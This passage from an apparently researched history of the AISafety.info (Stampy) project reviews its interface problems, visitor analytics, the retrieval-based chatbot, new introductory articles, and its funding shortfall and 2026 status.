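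Someone else liked the content but found the interface "very counterintuitive". Closing an answer did not close the questions that had appeared with it. In the example of ten opening questions, a reader who closed all three answers would still have 19 questions on the page, with no sign of which had led to which. Readers could clear them only by deleting part of the web address and reloading, or by clicking the Stampy logo. Some questions also seemed to have little to do with the answer they had appeared with.

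The team agreed that this was confusing and said it already planned to change how questions opened and closed. It thought the apparently random questions might be left over from an answer opened earlier, or might be ones that a writer had listed as related for reasons that weren't obvious, and that any others would be a bug. This criticism matters more than the one about underlines because the page was supposed to solve the FAQ problem by hiding questions until readers needed them, and it had no good way to hide them again.

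### What the visitor counts leave out

On the funding site Manifund, Rachel Weinberg asked how many people visited, how long they stayed, who they were and how the site helped them. Steven Kaas, who led the fellows, replied that aisafety.info had had 15,000 unique visitors in the past 30 days, before the soft launch. He added that the number was of little use for judging the longer term. He gave no figures for time spent on the site and no breakdown of the readers.

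Around the same time, the team estimated that its web addresses drew about 20,000 unique visitors a month in total, which it still considered low. Anyone who visited both the plain and playful versions of the site may have been counted twice. When someone asked how many visitors ended up wanting to get involved in AI safety, the team answered only the question about traffic.

The site's analytics software recorded what visitors did on the page, and a reviewer for the project watched every session involving the chatbot from early June to early August 2024. Many visitors scrolled around a bit and left, according to *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*. Some chose a suggested question and seemed to take the time to read the answer, but fewer went on to another. The reviewer thought this suggested "a very casual level of interest".

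The reviewer didn't count the sessions in each group, and many of the early ones were tests by developers. A recording also can't show whether someone understood what was on the screen. The project could have tested this by asking readers to explain an argument before and after reading about it, or by checking a few weeks later what they remembered. It did plan to try different versions of a page on different visitors, which could at least have shown which version people found easier to understand.

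Learning from the site may not always have been beneficial. In its funding application, the team admitted that its answers could lead people to bad decisions if common views in the field turned out to be wrong. Readers might also become convinced that AI will be enormously powerful but not that it is hard to align, and decide to help build it. Either mistake would do more harm if the site had a large audience.

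### The chatbot

The written answers covered common questions, but people can ask about AI in endless ways. The team built a chatbot, also called Stampy, for the rest. It drew on AlignmentSearch, an earlier conversational program associated with a group called AI Alignment McGill. AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?* gives the order of operations:

1. If the site already has a human-written answer to the question, the chatbot shows that.
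2. If not, it searches a curated collection of articles and blog posts on AI safety for relevant passages.
3. It gives those passages to a large language model, which writes a summary.
4. The site shows the summary with links to the sources.

This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, gives the model retrieved text to draw on besides its training and gives readers a way to check the answer. The answer can still be wrong, and the project warned users that the chatbot would sometimes make things up.

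The recordings from 2024 show visitors using the chatbot and running into some problems. One typed "What is instrumental convergence?" (the idea that very different goals can lead a machine to seek the same things, such as resources) and got a generated reply, although the site had a human-written one. The reviewer suggested matching typed questions to existing answers by meaning. Its absence was odd, since the project had offered that kind of search since the days of the wiki. Another visitor asked whether AI would kill everyone and got an error message.

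Some people did ask sincere questions. Someone in São Paulo asked why a superintelligent AI wouldn't just change its own objective, which two people had also asked, in different words, in the forum threads. A game programmer in Cape Town wanted advice on moving into AI safety. Others wrote in Spanish or Chinese. The reviewer found the replies to the sincere questions satisfactory, but the reviewer was an insider and judged only a small number of conversations. An expert who didn't know which answers came from the chatbot would have been a better judge.

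### A new home page and new introductions

By summer 2024, the developers were testing the chatbot alongside a redesign of the whole site. In the test version, each answer had its own page with a title at the top, which replaced the stack of partly expanded questions. The live site later had separate web addresses for its articles too.

The team also tried again to write a clear introduction. AISafety.info's *Community Feedback Request*, which probably dates from spring 2025, presents two new ones for "busy laypeople". One is a single 16-minute article for people who will read nothing else on the subject. The other is a series of 14 articles that take three to five minutes each. The series argues that AI far smarter than people may arrive soon, that it may end up opposed to us, that this could cause extinction, and that humanity has no real plan. The team then posted the articles one at a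 time on LessWrong. LessWrong's *AI alignment intro materials* dates one of the early articles to 16 April 2025 and the fifth, "AI may pursue goals", to 28 May.

The team wanted these introductions to be "a frank presentation of our beliefs". This is in slight tension with AISafety.info's stated policy, which is to reflect the views of AI safety researchers in general and to try to mention all the major positions when they disagree. The two aims are compatible if the team's beliefs are common among researchers, but a 16-minute article has little room for other views.

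A commenter on LessWrong recommended collapsible sections, because an article that answers every objection gets too long to finish, while one that leaves out an objection a reader cares about won't persuade that reader. The old interface was also meant to avoid this trade-off. The team liked the idea and asked for examples of sites that did it well. The commenter gave some, but thought that very heavy use of collapsible sections would be too much for a general audience.

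The team expected between a few thousand and tens of thousands of views, and hoped that a video Miles was making would bring many more. The site itself had not grown much by then. In AISafety.info's *What are some other introductions to AI safety?*, from 2025 or later, the team reported more than 300 articles, compared with 280 at the soft launch. So most of the hundreds of drafts never went live or replaced older answers. Revising an answer may help readers more than adding one, but the article count doesn't show how much revision there was.

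### "Stampy is about to die"

Around the time of the soft launch, the site also became part of a larger group of projects involving Alignment Ecosystem Development, a nonprofit that builds websites and other infrastructure for people in AI safety. Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2023 to March 2024*, another payout report, records a grant of $99,330 to the nonprofit. The money was for the equivalent of one and a quarter full-time workers for a year, plus web addresses and other costs. The site's share may have been small, since the nonprofit was involved in about 15 projects.

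The team later ran short of money and appealed for $40,000 on the donation site Every.org, writing in AISafety.info's *Keep Stampy Alive* that "Stampy is about to die." The project usually spent about $12,000 a month, close to the cost of five fellows at the original rate, but had cut this to $6,000 with what the team called a skeleton crew. Whatever it raised, the team promised to finish a video with Miles and a better chatbot that would satisfy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about extinction from AI. With more money, it would also write more articles, make short videos, translate the best articles on AI safety and run events.

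The team expected $40,000 to last three to four months, which implies spending at close to the old rate. At $6,000 a month, it would have lasted more than six months. So the appeal was for a return to normal work, and the project could have got by for a while on less.

The appeal raised very little. Its undated page showed $375 from five supporters on 15 February 2026 and $395 by May, about 1 per cent of the goal and enough for two days of reduced spending. The team was finishing a video and a chatbot when it wrote the appeal, which suggests that it did so after the new introductions, in the second half of 2025 or early 2026. The total covers only gifts made through that page, so a grant or a private donor may have kept the project going. The team doesn't seem to have announced either a rescue or a closure.

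The site was still running in spring 2026. *Volunteer projects*, a list that the directory site AISafety.com updated on 24 March 2026, lists the site as active and in need of volunteers to suggest changes to articles through Google Docs. It lists no need for writers or programmers, which fits a project that had cut back to maintenance. The collection of research that the chatbot searches also needed someone to maintain it, or the chatbot's answers would gradually go out of date.

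Volunteers had been writing a replacement for the Discord bot, called Stampede, which can serve several servers and chat services at once. By March 2026 it had a basic framework but lacked the features that members of Miles's server would use every day, and the project needed a new developer to take over. The original bot may still have been running then.

The old wiki was not used to produce the site's answers after the move to Google Docs. Nobody seems to have announced its end, and it may survive somewhere as an archive. The March list doesn't mention it, but does include a proposal for a new community wiki about AI safety, with open editing and a layer of reviewed pages, which still needed someone to run it.
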